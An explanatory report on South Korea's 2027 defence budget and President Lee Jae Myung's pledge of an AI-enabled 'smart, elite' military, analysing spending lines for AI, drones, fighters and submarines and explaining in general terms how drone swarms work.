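# South Korea's 2027 Budget Pledge to Build an AI-Enabled "Smart, Elite" Military

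## What Lee pledged, and the armed forces it concerns

President Lee Jae Myung, who took office in June 2025, told parliament on 2 November 2026 that the 2027 budget would help turn the armed forces into a "smart, elite force" with AI, robots and drones. The phrase is the usual English translation of 스마트 정예 강군, the South Korean government's term for a military that relies more on technology and skilled personnel than on numbers. South and North Korea fought from 1950 to 1953 and have an armistice but no peace treaty. Since then, the South has relied partly on conscripting young men to guard the border, and the number of young men is falling.

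Lee made the pledge in his annual address asking the National Assembly, South Korea's parliament, to pass the government's budget. The speech was mostly about growth, welfare and the regions, with one passage on defence. Lee also announced 21.3 trillion won (about $16 billion) for chipmaking and AI, but he presented that sum separately from the defence budget, and it goes to industry, including data centres and robotics.

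### The pledge, clause by clause

Lee promised to "rapidly transform our military into a smart, elite force" through "integrated manned and unmanned systems based on AI, robots and drones", according to the translation in Hürriyet Daily News' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027*. Yi Ha-young (2026), in *李대통령, 국회서 820조 예산안 시정연설* for the news site Insight, reported the original Korean as "AI·로봇·드론 기반의 유·무인 복합체계를 구축하여 스마트 정예 강군으로 신속히 대전환하겠다". The last noun, 강군, literally means "strong army", so the original also promises strength, which the English translation omits.

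Those words come at the end of a longer sentence. Lee began it with a purpose, "firm self-reliant defence" (확고한 자력 방위). Before mentioning the robots, he listed the forces South Korea needs for an early return of wartime operational control and "powerful core assets" such as nuclear-powered submarines and the KF-21 fighter. The sentence as a whole is a pledge about depending less on the United States.

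The KF-21 is South Korea's home-developed fighter jet. Choi Ran (2026), in *[2027년 예산안] 국방비, 73조⋯KF-21 예산 두배·핵잠 예산 첫 반영*, set out the production plan: 40 aircraft of a first version, meant mainly for air combat, by 2028, then 80 of a second that also carries a Korean long-range missile for ground targets. The cabinet asked for 96.6 billion won for the submarine, the first such item in any South Korean defence budget, with the aim of launching the lead boat in the mid-2030s. President Trump agreed in 2025 to share the technology and said that a yard in Philadelphia would build the vessel, according to AJC's *South Korean president calls for aggressive AI spending in budget speech* (2025). Lee now speaks of a submarine made with South Korea's own technology. Jets and submarines need small numbers of highly trained people, which suits the word "elite", but they cannot replace infantry conscripts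 on guard duty.

The remaining item in Lee's sentence is the manned-unmanned combined system (유·무인 복합체계), in which people and crewed equipment operate with drones or robots as one unit. This is the part that bears on troop numbers. Lee did not say which units would get the machines first, what share of a unit's work they would do, or how far a machine may act without a human order.

Yi's summary of the speech did not mention conscription or the size of the force. The measure for service members reported in the news was pay of around 3 million won a month (some $2,250) for junior officers and non-commissioned officers, according to Chae Seok-won (2026), in *[이 대통령 시정연설] "성장이냐 분배냐 낡은 이분법적 논쟁서 벗어나야*. Lee had explained the link between machines and the shortage of soldiers a month earlier, on Armed Forces Day.

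### Wartime operational control

Operational control is the authority to direct troops in an operation. South Korea commands its own forces in peacetime. In a war, most of them would come under the Combined Forces Command, a joint headquarters led by an American general with a South Korean deputy. In July 1950, a few weeks into the Korean War, President Syngman Rhee placed his army under the American-led United Nations Command. The Combined Forces Command took over operational control in 1978, and Seoul regained peacetime control in 1994. The two governments agreed in 2007 to transfer wartime control in 2012, then postponed the date twice. Since 2014 the transfer has depended on three conditions instead of a date: South Korea must have the capabilities to lead the combined defence, it must be able to respond to North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles, and the security situation must be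 stable enough. After the transfer, the alliance would still have a joint command, but a South Korean general would lead it with an American deputy.

Because the conditions concern capabilities, an earlier transfer costs money, which is why the budget speech mentions command. Janes, the defence publisher, reported that the ministry requested 12.17 trillion won for this purpose, 35 per cent more than in 2026. It listed better radios between aircraft and ground troops and a system for distributing military information in wartime. Choi's examples are more old-fashioned. Spending on equipment for special forces who infiltrate enemy territory would rise from 9.8 billion to 134.8 billion won, and spending on unguided rockets for the Chunmoo launcher would roughly triple to 550.4 billion. Little in these lists is AI, and much of what Lee's sentence promises is conventional rearmament, so it would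 be wrong to treat the whole defence increase as an investment in robots.

Lee's wording is political too. He said 환수, "taking back", rather than the neutral 전환, "transfer", used in Choi's report. On Armed Forces Day in 2026 he called self-reliant defence a matter of sovereignty and placed himself in a line of presidents from Park Chung-hee, who founded the arms industry so that the country could make its own rifles, to Roh Moo-hyun, who pressed for wartime control in the 2000s.

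### Who serves

The armed forces that Lee wants to transform had about 450,000 active members in mid-2025, well below the level a few years earlier. The army is far larger than the navy (which includes the marines) or the air force.

Conscripts (병사) are the largest group. The law requires every able-bodied South Korean man to serve, and most do so in their early twenties, often partway through a university degree. Women don't have to serve, but they may volunteer as officers or non-commissioned officers. A medical examination determines which men do active duty and which do another form of service, such as work in a public office. Active duty lasts 18 months in the army and the marines, 20 months in the navy and 21 in the air force. These short terms are a drawback for a technological army because conscripts who have learned to run a complicated system soon leave.

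Non-commissioned officers (부사관) are volunteers who typically sign up for several years. They lead small teams, look after equipment and have most of the practical knowledge in a unit. Officers (장교) command units and come from the service academies, university training corps and officer candidate courses. Many of them leave after a few years. The Korean word 간부 covers both officers and non-commissioned officers. When Lee speaks of a force built around 간부, he means one with fewer conscripts and more volunteers.

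Men who finish active duty stay in the reserve for eight years and train for a few days in most of those years, so the reserve is several times larger than the active force but far less practised. Lee wants to add standing reservists, former soldiers who return to a unit for paid duty on many more days a year.

### How the phrase developed

As a candidate in the spring of 2025, Lee questioned whether keeping hundreds of thousands of young men in barracks still amounted to real fighting power. He proposed selective conscription, which would let them choose between a short conscript term and a longer, paid professional one.

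As president, Lee put the idea most sharply in a Facebook post on self-reliant defence on 21 September 2025. He wrote that the military must change from a "conscription-based, manpower-heavy force" into a specialised, smart and elite one, in Asiae's translation (*From a Manpower-Heavy Army of the Past*). He claimed that 50 soldiers with the right equipment could handle tens of thousands of enemy troops. The ratio is rhetoric and could not be used to plan an army. The equipment he listed deserves more attention, because it included armed autonomous drones and combat robots that detect, decide, aim and fire on their own. In the sentence he read to parliament in 2026, Lee named robots and drones but made no claim about their autonomy.

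At the Armed Forces Day ceremony on 1 October 2025, ten days after the post, Lee set out three policy directions. The first was to restructure the armed forces into a "smart, elite and powerful military", as The Korea Times' *President emphasizes recovery of OPCON, defense budget boost on Armed Forces Day* (2025) reported. ("OPCON" is short for operational control.) He again named AI combat robots and autonomous drones. He also linked the restructuring to the defence industry, which was meant to bring economic growth as well as security, according to Asiae's *[Full Text] President Lee Jaemyung's Address on the 77th Armed Forces Day*.

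Lee's budget speech of 4 November 2025 is the closest match to his 2026 speech. In the version carried by the broadcaster eNCA, he promised to replace conventional weapons with systems "suited for the AI era" and to "swiftly transform our military into an elite, smart force". He asked for an 8.2 per cent increase in defence spending, the same percentage he requested a year later.

The government then began to specify what the phrase meant. In a New Year message, *鵬程萬里* (Ministry of National Defense, 2026), the defence minister announced that the reform roadmap would get under way in earnest in 2026. On 26 May, a new Future Defense Strategy Committee met for the first time, in the naval port of Jinhae. There Lee named nuclear-powered submarines and the early return of wartime control as core tasks, and described a future military that would rely more on AI, drones and robots than on superior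 numbers, according to Asiae's *President Lee: "Nuclear-Powered Submarines Symbolize Our Commitment to Self-Reliant Security"* (2026). Financial News (2026) reported that he also called for support for young companies in robotics, drones and space.

Lee gave the fullest statement of the pledge in his Armed Forces Day speech of 1 October 2026, the text of which appeared in NewsTomato's *이 대통령 "선택적 모병제 통해 간부 중심 전환"(전문)* (2026). He described two pressures on the military: technology that is changing how wars are fought, and a "population cliff" that leaves fewer men to call up. He said South Korea would build a smart, elite force by improving its AI and its manned-unmanned combined systems and restructuring the forces to match. Selective conscription would bring in more non-commissioned officers with technical skills, a single military academy would train officers for joint operations, and standing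 reservists would strengthen the reserve. The future weapons he listed included high-energy lasers that shoot down incoming threats and a command system that uses AI.

The plan in this speech combines machines with a different mix of soldiers, including more professionals. The single sentence of 2 November mentions only the machines. The ministry included both when it explained the 2027 budget to Janes, describing a move from a troop-centred to a technology-centred military and a new force structure to cope with the decline in personnel.

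### What is new in 2026

The goal of an AI-enabled military is older than Lee's presidency. The previous government, under President Yoon Suk Yeol, adopted a reform plan called Defense Innovation 4.0 in 2023. Like Lee, it aimed to build a strong military based on AI and advanced science, and gave the shrinking pool of conscripts as one reason. Its plan was more precise than Lee's pledge about the stages for manned-unmanned systems, which were to be remote-controlled at first, then partly autonomous, and finally autonomous. The plan's first task was countering North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles. Lee has kept the main programme for that purpose, the "three-axis system" for detecting and intercepting missiles and striking back, and in October 2026 he promised to develop it further.

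Lee changed how AI is presented by linking it to an early return of wartime control and, at least on Armed Forces Day, to a new way of recruiting. Both themes date from 2025, as does the phrase "smart, elite". The 2026 additions are more practical. The submarine has a budget line for the first time, and KF-21 production money more than doubles, from 1.4 trillion to 3.3 trillion won. Selective conscription, previously a campaign proposal, now appears in a presidential address to the troops, and a pay rise is meant to make the junior professional ranks more attractive. Lee repeated his promise from an earlier budget speech to transform the force "rapidly", but in that sentence he gave no date or troop figure by which anyone could later check it.

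### From proposal to vote

The budget took three months to become final. On 1 September 2026, the cabinet approved the government's proposal, which included 73.28 trillion won for defence. Lee appealed to both parties for support the same day, according to The Korea Times' *Lee calls for bipartisan cooperation for 2027 government budget* (2026). The cabinet sent the proposal to the National Assembly that month.

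He repeated the appeal in the speech of 2 November and asked for a vote by 2 December, the constitutional deadline, which falls 30 days before the financial year opens on 1 January. The constitution lets the Assembly cut the government's figures freely but not raise them without the government's consent. Lee said he would adopt better ideas from either side, according to Park Soo-hyung (2026), in *[전문] 李대통령 "내년 예산안은 미래선점·성장확산 예산*. Because his party held a majority, the budget was always likely to pass.

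The Assembly passed the budget on 2 December. It gives defence 72.66 trillion won, about 0.6 trillion less than the cabinet requested but 7.3 per cent more than in 2026 (Yi Jong-yoon, 2026, *내년 국방예산 72조6559억 확정*). The Assembly kept the pay rise, so a newly appointed staff sergeant, the lowest rank of non-commissioned officer, will earn about 3 million won a month (Ham Cheol-min, 2026, *하사 1호봉 월 보수 300만원 수준으로... 내년 국방예산 사상 첫 70조원 돌파*).

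## What counts as defence AI spending in the 2027 budget

The defence ministry attributes 721.3 billion won (about $540 million) to AI and manned-unmanned combined systems, about 1 per cent of the 72.66 trillion won that the National Assembly approved for defence. This figure does not cover everything the armed forces will spend on AI and robots, because the ministry lists drones separately and the government announced a larger sum under a similar name in September. By every official measure, the spending is still small compared with spending on fighter jets, missiles and wages.

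### Where the 72.66 trillion won goes

The 2027 defence budget totals 72.6559 trillion won, 4.95 trillion (7.3 per cent) more than in 2026. According to Yi Jong-yoon, the ministry allocates 49.84 trillion to force operation (전력운영비), which covers pay, food, training and maintenance for the existing force. Another 22.29 trillion goes to force improvement (방위력개선비), which covers developing and buying weapons, and the remaining 0.525 trillion goes to conscription administration. Force improvement spending rises by 11.7 per cent, about twice the 5.5 per cent rise in force operation spending.

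Personnel was the largest single cost in the 2026 defence budget, at 23.7 trillion won, according to the Ministry of National Defense's *Status of the defense budget over the last 5 years*. That was more than a third of the budget and more than all weapons programmes combined. The same table lists 833 billion won for "defense informatization", roughly the ministry's computing and networks. The table does not show how much of that was for AI, but the 2026 informatization total was already larger than the AI and manned-unmanned line will be in 2027.

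### The new accounting basis

The Ministry of National Defense now calculates the defence budget as total expenditure (총지출). Its earlier published totals, such as the one in *Defense budget for 2022* (2023), covered only the general account, the government's main pot of tax money. They left out special accounts for moving military bases and funds for soldiers' welfare and pensions, which the ministry lists in an outline of the 2023 budget (국방부, 2024). The new total includes these and conscription administration.

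The 2026 budget is 65.86 trillion won on the old basis and 67.70 trillion on the new one, so the change adds 1.84 trillion. Conscription administration accounts for 0.52 trillion of that, and almost all the rest falls under force operation. Base relocation and welfare are the most likely source of the remainder, although the ministry's figures do not itemise it.

The ministry's table on the old basis stops at 2026, so the 2027 equivalent has to be estimated. Subtracting the same 1.84 trillion from the enacted total gives about 70.8 trillion, and raising the old 2026 total by 7.3 per cent gives about 70.7 trillion. On either estimate, the budget would have passed 70 trillion under the old method too, though by a much smaller margin, although Yi Jong-yoon's report links passing that mark to the new method. The old-basis total would have stayed below 70 trillion only if the items it excludes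 had grown by more than 40 per cent in a year.

The change affects growth rates more. Comparing 72.66 trillion won with the 65.86 trillion in the ministry's older table gives a rise of 10.3 per cent, but more than a quarter of that rise comes from the accounting change. The official figure of 7.3 per cent uses the new basis for both years.

### Two official measures of AI spending

When the cabinet approved its proposal on 1 September, the government said investment in manned-unmanned combined systems using AI, robots and drones would rise from 0.8 trillion to 1.2 trillion won, Choi reported. Two days later, the defence ministry announced 772.7 billion won for AI-based systems and manned-unmanned teaming, up 55.5 per cent, according to MLex's *South Korean defense ministry to spend 55% more on AI, new tech* (2026). After the December vote, the ministry's figure was 721.3 billion won, up 45.2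 per cent from 496.8 billion.

Both of the ministry's growth rates start from the same 2026 amount, so its September and December figures almost certainly cover the same category before and after parliament's changes. The government's figure of 1.2 trillion won must cover a wider one. Alongside that figure, Choi listed 50 billion won for upgrading the surveillance system at the general outpost (GOP), the line of guard posts and fences along the southern edge of the Demilitarized Zone, and 169.9 billion won for robots that find and remove explosives. If both items belong to the 1.2 trillion, they make up less than a fifth of it.

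Drones may be the missing part, since the government included them in its description but the ministry lists them under a separate heading. The enacted budget gives 774.6 billion won to drones and defences against them, up 14.1 per cent. According to Yi Jong-yoon, this includes research on swarms, exploding drones for infantry squads, a certification scheme, a system for controlling military drone traffic and 67.3 billion won for training "500,000 drone warriors". The only AI project for which he gave a figure is a new 28.5 billion won trial of physical AI, meaning AI that acts in the world through robots, vehicles or other machines. Most of the money under both headings is not tied to a named project in these accounts.

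Nobody has shown that the ministry's budget lines for drones and manned-unmanned combined systems are separate. The ministry announced them side by side with different growth rates, and *South Korea supercharges defense budget to record levels* (Arthur, 2026) also describes them as distinct items. But a drone that flies with a crewed unit is by definition part of a manned-unmanned combined system, so it could appear under either line or both. The two lines also add up to more than the government's own figure in both years, so either the government left some drone projects out of its category or the lines overlap. Their sum is therefore not a reliable figure for the AI budget.

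The ministry appears to sort its spending by purpose rather than by technology. In Yi Jong-yoon's account, a medium-altitude reconnaissance drone, allocated 61.1 billion won in 2027, is grouped with measures to deter North Korea's missiles. Chips for AI weapons are listed under future technology, with 56.5 billion won for development, along with aircraft engines at 9 billion and laser weapons at 12.1 billion. None of these four items is obviously in the AI budget line, though the drone and the chips are plainly relevant to an "AI-enabled" military.

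The label can also include equipment that uses little AI. A bomb-disposal robot that a soldier steers remotely may need very little, yet it fits the description of a manned-unmanned system. The 721.3 billion is best read as spending on AI and unmanned equipment together, and there is no way to tell how much of it pays for software that makes decisions.

Comparisons with earlier years also need care. The news aggregator Particle.news, in *South Korea Unveils 66.3 Trillion Won Defense Budget*, put the 2026 budget request for AI-enabled manned-unmanned combat systems at 340.2 billion won, but the ministry now uses 496.8 billion won as its 2026 baseline. Parliament may have added money to the request, or the ministry may have widened the category. An aggregator is weak evidence, but the gap is large enough that a long-term growth trend based on these labels may be unreliable.

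### How the AI money compares

The table shows the main amounts in trillion won, all on the new basis. The lower rows are themes that span the three parts of the budget, and some overlap, so they do not add up to the total. The 2026 drone figure is calculated from the ministry's growth rate.

| | 2026 | 2027 proposed | 2027 enacted | Share of enacted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole defence budget | 67.70 | 73.28 | 72.66 | 100% |
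| Force operation | 47.23 | 50.04 | 49.84 | 68.6% |
| Force improvement | 19.95 | 22.71 | 22.29 | 30.7% |
| Conscription administration | 0.518 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.7% |
| Operational control and self-reliant defence | 9.02 | 12.17 | 11.92 | 16.4% |
| KF-21 production | 1.4 | 3.3 | – | – |
| Drones and counter-drones | about 0.68 | – | 0.775 | 1.1% |
| AI and manned-unmanned systems (ministry) | 0.497 | 0.773 | 0.721 | 1.0% |
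| AI, robot and drone combined systems (government) | 0.8 | 1.2 | – | – |

The government asked for more than four times as much for KF-21 production as the ministry asked for AI and manned-unmanned systems. The package for operational control and self-reliant defence, which includes the KF-21 and the nuclear-powered submarine, is over 16 times the size of the AI line.

AI spending is growing quickly but remains a small part of the defence budget. The ministry's AI category is rising by 45.2 per cent in 2027, but this adds only 0.22 trillion won, less than 5 per cent of the increase in defence spending. The operational control package is rising by 32.1 per cent, which adds 2.9 trillion won, nearly 60 per cent of the increase. Even with no overlap between them, the AI and drone lines would make up only about 2 per cent of the defence budget.

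The 2027 budget mainly pays for conventional weapons and serving personnel. A small share for AI does not by itself show that Lee's pledge is empty, because research and trials cost less than mass production, and small drones are cheap next to a fighter jet.

### The 21.3 trillion won for AI and chips

Jun Ji-hye (2026) reported in *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget* that the 21.3 trillion won Lee announced for industry would fund three "megaprojects": semiconductors, physical AI and AI data centres. This includes 2.6 trillion won for physical AI demonstration projects, and the wider AI plan provides for 10,000 graphics processors to help train a national AI model. The government put military assets under a separate priority, public safety and economic security, with 38.3 trillion won. That amount also covers veterans, disaster prevention and the response to drugs, so it does not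 measure the defence budget. Civilian ministries also have their own AI funding. The science ministry requested 29.6 trillion won in total, with a focus on AI projects, according to Money Today's *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government* (2026).

Weapons purchases therefore appear to lie outside the 21.3 trillion won, and defence is unlikely to be a large part of that sum. The government could have counted the defence ministry's physical AI trial among the civilian demonstration projects, which have much the same name and purpose, but the trial's 28.5 billion won would be only about 0.13% of the total. No available breakdown shows whether the trial was included.

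The 21.3 trillion won for AI and chips happens to match a separate defence figure reported in the same week. The Korea Times' *Defense ministry seeks 8.2% budget increase for 2027 amid OPCON transition* (2026) reported that the ministry planned to spend 21.3 trillion won on capabilities needed for the transfer of wartime control, up from 18.6 trillion, whereas the money for AI and chips nearly doubled. The ministry's figure also covers much more than the 12.17 trillion that Janes gave for the same purpose. It equals about 94 per cent of the proposed force improvement spending, so it must include almost every weapons programme or some operating money.

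### What parliament changed

The Assembly cut 814.4 billion won from the government proposal and added 192.6 billion, a net reduction of 621.8 billion. More than half of the cut, 468.9 billion, came from lowering the assumed exchange rate from 1,490 won to the dollar to 1,360. South Korea buys some weapons and parts in dollars, so the same orders now cost fewer won. The saving implies dollar purchases of roughly $3.6 billion.

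Excluding the exchange-rate effect, the Assembly cut about 345 billion won, which Ham attributed to the state of individual projects. With the same exclusion, the net cut after additions was about 0.2 per cent of the government's request.

The ministry's AI and manned-unmanned line fell by 51.4 billion won, or 6.7 per cent, between September and December, compared with 0.8 per cent for defence as a whole. Arthur reported a proposed rise of almost 20 per cent for the drone line, but the enacted rise is 14.1 per cent. The available accounts do not explain either reduction, though the exchange rate may again account for some of it. The Assembly increased funding for research on drone swarms from 0.1 billion to 15.1 billion won. The new money for chips, engines and lasers seems not to have been cut, since the three enacted amounts add up to 77.6 billion won, exactly what the ministry had requested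 for new technology projects.

The largest addition that Yi Jong-yoon named is 92.5 billion won towards moving aircraft out of the Gwangju air base, in the south-west, to make room for a semiconductor cluster. This spending has little to do with fighting power. The Korea Herald's *2027 defense budget to rise 7.3%, surpassing 70 tr-won mark* (2026) reported that the air force's 1st Fighter Wing will move temporarily to bases in Yecheon, Seosan and Chungju. The newspaper linked the whole 192.6 billion won to this relocation, but Yi Jong-yoon's breakdown does not support that, because it includes another 37.7 billion won for higher compensation to people affected by military noise.

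With the 92.5 billion won for Gwangju, the defence budget is paying to help the chip industry. The usual worry is the opposite, that AI and chip funds are quietly paying for weapons. Parliament added the money after the government announced its 21.3 trillion won figure in September, so that figure cannot include it.

### Objections to the spending

The main opposition People Power Party attacked the whole budget without singling out defence. Yi Whan-woo (2026), in *Lee pitches future-oriented fund as he seeks parliamentary support for record-high budget*, reported that the party accused the government of draining state coffers. Its lawmakers protested in the Assembly building against rising national debt and a new 162 trillion won fund for young people, future industries, the regions and education. Lee replied that the fund would pay for growth and steady the public finances now that tax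 revenue swings more widely.

The government can afford the 2027 defence budget. Thanks to a boom in chip sales, it expected revenue of 880.8 trillion won against planned spending of 820.9 trillion. Defence is also growing more slowly than the rest of the budget, so its share falls from about 9.3 per cent in 2026 to 8.8 per cent in the final 2027 budget.

The opposition's complaint is stronger over the longer term. Chip revenue can fall quickly, while the government will be paying for submarines and fighters well into the 2030s. Seoul has also agreed to raise defence spending to 3.5 per cent of GDP by 2035, in line with American demands, from the 2.33 per cent proposed for 2027. At the GDP forecast for 2027, 3.5 per cent would be around 110 trillion won, 50 per cent more than the enacted budget. Lee's fund might offset a year or two of weak tax revenue, but it does not provide a way to fund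 permanently higher defence spending.

Anti-militarist critics object to the purpose of the money. Ben McGrath argued in *South Korea passes record military budget* (2026) that Seoul is preparing for war alongside the United States, above all against China. The article appeared on the World Socialist Web Site, which the Trotskyist International Committee of the Fourth International publishes. McGrath also argued that arms exports draw South Korea into its customers' wars by giving it a stake in their victories. As evidence, he cited Seoul's decision in November to extend the range of the Cheonghae unit, its naval force in the Middle East, closer to Iran. He also noted that the budget raises a support package for smaller arms exporters from 51.2 billion to 62.7 billion won.

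The ministry justifies the increase by citing a worsening security environment and a shrinking pool of conscripts. The government says the transfer of wartime control would strengthen the alliance while giving South Korea more responsibility. McGrath reported this position and rejected it.

American pressure helped set the spending target, as McGrath says, but such pressure does not always mean preparation for a joint war. In August 2026 President Trump said he would scale back military exercises with South Korea and called them "totally inappropriate and hostile", as Arthur reported. Doubts about American support would give South Korea its own reason to spend more. The missile defences in the budget also fit the ministry's stated concern with North Korea, although a nuclear-powered submarine could be useful against China too.

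McGrath did not show that arms exports motivated the naval decision, and the support package is less than 0.1 per cent of the defence budget. The KF-21 is better evidence for his concern, because the government is speeding up its production partly to sell more weapons abroad.

South Korea's defence budget is about one and a half times North Korea's annual national income and more than 30 times past estimates of the North's military budget, according to Edaily's *韓 국방비 사상 첫 70조 돌파…北 1년 국민소득의 1.5배* (2026). Critics of the budget's size can also cite this gap, but spending is a poor guide to the military balance because North Korea has nuclear weapons, which the South does not, and pays its soldiers very little.

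## Drones and manned-unmanned combined systems

Most of the drones in the 2027 budget need little AI. Soldiers steer many of them by hand, and others follow a route set before take-off. The clearest exception is research on drone swarms, which will receive 15.1 billion won (about $11 million), or 2 per cent of what the ministry will spend on drones and counter-drone defences.

### Four terms that reports run together

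A remote pilot controls a drone continuously over a radio link while watching video from it, and loses control if the link fails. *Practical suggestions for development of『manned & unmanned complex combat performance plan』* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) examined army drones from the pilot's side and found that pilots have trouble judging depth and that the military needs to secure radio frequencies for its drones. To help with depth, it proposed first-person-view flying as Ukrainian forces practise it.

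An automated machine carries out fixed instructions by itself. An automated drone can follow a list of map coordinates, hover in wind or return home when it loses its signal. Light-show drones are usually automated, since each one follows a preset path.

An AI-enabled machine uses software trained on examples to interpret sensor data or choose its next action. One common type of program learns from thousands of images to mark lorries in video and estimate the probability that each label is correct. It can handle scenes that its programmers did not describe in advance, but it can also make unexpected mistakes.

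A manned-unmanned combined system is a mixed unit of people and machines, however the machines are controlled. Both an infantry squad with one hand-flown quadcopter and a fighter pilot with AI-flown escorts fit the definition.

A single drone can combine several of these features. A soldier might steer it by hand while it holds its height automatically and AI software outlines vehicles on the screen. News coverage often skips these differences. The OECD's *South Korea Plans Large-Scale Deployment of AI-Enabled Suicide Drones and Drone Warriors* (2026), a machine-written database entry that does not represent the organisation's views, classed South Korea's planned drones as AI systems because military drones "typically rely on AI". But a long-range attack drone can fly to fixed coordinates with only satellite navigation and an autopilot.

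The table sorts the main programmes in the enacted budget by type. The ministry does not classify them this way, so the "Type" column is an inference from what each programme has to do. A dash means the December budget reports give no separate amount or date.

| Programme | 2027 amount (billion won) | Type | Stage | Due date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone swarms | 15.1 | AI-enabled | Research | – |
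| Squad-level attack drones | – | Mostly remotely piloted | Purchase | – |
| "500,000 drone warriors" | 67.3 | Remotely piloted | Under way since 2025 | 60,000 training drones by 2029 |
| K-Blue UAS certification | – | A certificate, no AI needed | Being set up | – |
| Integrated drone control system | – | Automated | Being set up | – |
| Medium-altitude reconnaissance drone | 61.1 | Remotely piloted and automated | Entering service | "Early" deployment |
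| Defence chips | 56.5 | Component for AI-enabled weapons | New development | – |

Swarm research and training account for only about 11 per cent of the drone and counter-drone budget line. Yi Jong-yoon gave no amounts for the rest.

### How a swarm works

In a swarm, drones share information and divide the work among themselves, so one person can direct many of them. South Korea's project is still at the research stage, so the following steps describe swarms in general.

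Each drone first calculates its position from satellite signals and motion sensors. It scans the ground with a camera, and recognition software creates a short record of each object of interest, with its type, its location and the confidence level of the identification.

The drones then send each other these records instead of video, which would overload the radio link. Each drone also relays its neighbours' messages, so a drone behind a hill can stay in contact. Software compares the records to find duplicates, since two sightings of a lorry in nearly the same place at the same time are probably of the same lorry.

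The software then divides the tasks among the drones. If *c*<sub>ij</sub> is a quantity to be minimized when drone *i* is sent to task *j*, such as minutes of flight, the software searches for the assignment with the lowest total, Σ *c*<sub>ij</sub>*x*<sub>ij</sub>. Here *x*<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if drone *i* takes task *j* and 0 otherwise, and every task must go to exactly one drone. Suppose drone A is two minutes from a gap in a fence and three from a ridge, while drone B is three minutes from the gap and nine from the ridge. Sending A to its nearest task, the gap, leaves the ridge to B and takes 11 minutes of flight in total, while sending A to the ridge and B to the gap takes six. When the swarm loses a drone, the software repeats the calculation with those that remain.

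The operator marks the search area and the places to avoid, prioritizes tasks, watches the drones' combined sightings on a map and can recall the drones, but no longer flies them. The rules for autonomous firing determine whether a person must also approve each attack.

Even a drone swarm uses AI for only some of its functions. Recognising objects usually requires AI, but navigation and messaging are ordinary automation, and conventional mathematics can divide tasks among the drones. A swarm also has weaknesses that a single hand-flown drone does not. Jamming can split the group so that two drones choose the same task, and one drone's false identification can spread to all the others.

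Ham reported that parliament added almost all of the project's 2027 money. In June 2026 the ministry listed AI-based swarms among the next-generation drones it would introduce in stages, according to a government article reposted in Say Hi Korean's *국방부, 드론 2만 대 확보·50만 드론 전사 양성…AI 군집드론·자폭무인기 전력화* (2026). It did not set a date for the first swarm unit.

### Attack drones

A squad-level attack drone is a small aircraft that carries an explosive charge. A soldier launches it and flies it into the target, typically steering by camera. This lets a squad hit a target behind a wall or hill without waiting for artillery. These drones belong to a wider class called loitering munitions, which can circle over an area until a target appears.

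The ministry announced in June 2026 that it would quickly buy more than 20,000 cheap, expendable drones, including small loitering munitions and short-range reconnaissance models (Jeon, 2026, *S. Korea to field 20,000 drones, train 500,000 'drone warriors'*). On 16 November the National Assembly's defence committee voted to add a net 1.42 trillion won to the defence budget but cut money for attack drones (Park Su-chan, 2026, *KF-21·아파치 예산 늘었는데…GOP·자폭드론은 왜 깎였나*). The Assembly did not approve the committee's overall increase in its final vote. The enacted budget still includes squad-level attack drones, though it is unclear how much money they lost.

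South Korea will buy larger models abroad. According to Financial News' *Homegrown Unmanned Systems Neglected* (2026), the cabinet's proposal included 38.4 billion won for medium-range loitering munitions from foreign suppliers, 95 per cent of what the procurement agency had requested. The military had already bought 180 Polish Warmates, a model Ukraine uses.

The ministry also wants a long-range attack drone called K-LUCAS to strike important targets and enemy air defences. According to Majumdar's *South Korea plans rapid expansion of UAV, C-UAS capabilities*, it is modelled on the American LUCAS, which is about three metres long, costs between $10,000 and $55,000 and imitates Iran's Shahed 136. Majumdar found it unclear whether South Korea would build the drone or buy it from the United States, although Jeon described it as Korean-developed.

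Such a weapon is meant to be cheap enough to send in large numbers, so that the defender runs out of missiles. But Bizhankook's *The Real Homework for the 1 Billion Won ‘K-LUCAS’ Kamikaze Drone* put the price at 1 billion won (about $750,000), at least 13 times the price of the American version. At that price, K-LUCAS would be closer to a conventional missile than to a disposable drone. The ministry plans to simplify the requirements where it can. Its stated reason is speed, but the changes might also lower the cost.

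### The reconnaissance drone and defence chips

The medium-altitude reconnaissance drone, or MUAV, is a large aircraft that observes distant areas for hours at a time. An autopilot usually flies such aircraft while a crew on the ground operates the sensors and studies the images. AI could help analysts search the images, but the aircraft can do its job without it. The ministry wants the MUAV in service early, together with the L-SAM air defence missile. The 61.1 billion won therefore supports an aircraft that is close to entering service, unlike the money for swarms.

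The 56.5 billion won for chips is much more directly about AI. Yi Jong-yoon described them as the brains of AI weapons. A drone that sends its video to a distant computer for analysis loses that analysis when an enemy jams the link, but with a suitable processor on board it can recognise objects by itself. The chip must also draw little power, because a small drone runs only on its battery. Development begins in 2027 and the chips then have to be built into working weapons, so soldiers will not see a result that year, and the drones the military is buying now are unlikely to benefit.

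### Training "500,000 drone warriors"

A ministry official said in Bahk (2026), *Korea launches joint drone headquarters*, that the number 500,000 stands for the whole military and that the goal is for every service member to fly a drone as readily as they use a rifle. The number is higher than the active force, which was about 450,000 in mid-2025. The army's policy chief, Lee Kyung-jin, called 500,000 "a conceptual and policy term" that also covers careers and start-ups in the drone industry, according to Asia Business Daily's *Army to Equip Soldiers with Drones Like Rifles*. Instead of creating a separate branch for drone pilots, the army will let soldiers in infantry, armour and other branches earn a special qualification.

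When the ministry launched the scheme in September 2025, it also said conscripts would benefit by leaving with a useful skill, according to The Star's *South Korean military to boost unmanned capabilities by training 500,000 ‘drone warriors’* (2025). Trainees fly small commercial drones by hand, so the scheme involves little or no AI.

The military plans to introduce about 11,000 training drones in 2026 and to have around 60,000 by 2029, roughly one per squad. Defence Minister Ahn Gyu-back first announced 110,000 by 2029, but the ministry later corrected him, according to Shim and Kim (2026) in *South Korea says it will train 500,000 ‘drone warriors’*. Even the lower number is a steep increase, since the armed forces had only about 1,100 such drones before the scheme began, according to Militarnyi's *South Korea to Train 500,000 Drone Operators*.

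The ministry has set targets for drones but has not said how many people it will train in 2027, so the cost per person depends on an assumption. Dividing the 67.3 billion won by 500,000 people gives about 135,000 won ($100) each. If the ministry spread the training evenly over the three years to 2029, it would train about 167,000 people in 2027 and spend about 400,000 won ($300) on each.

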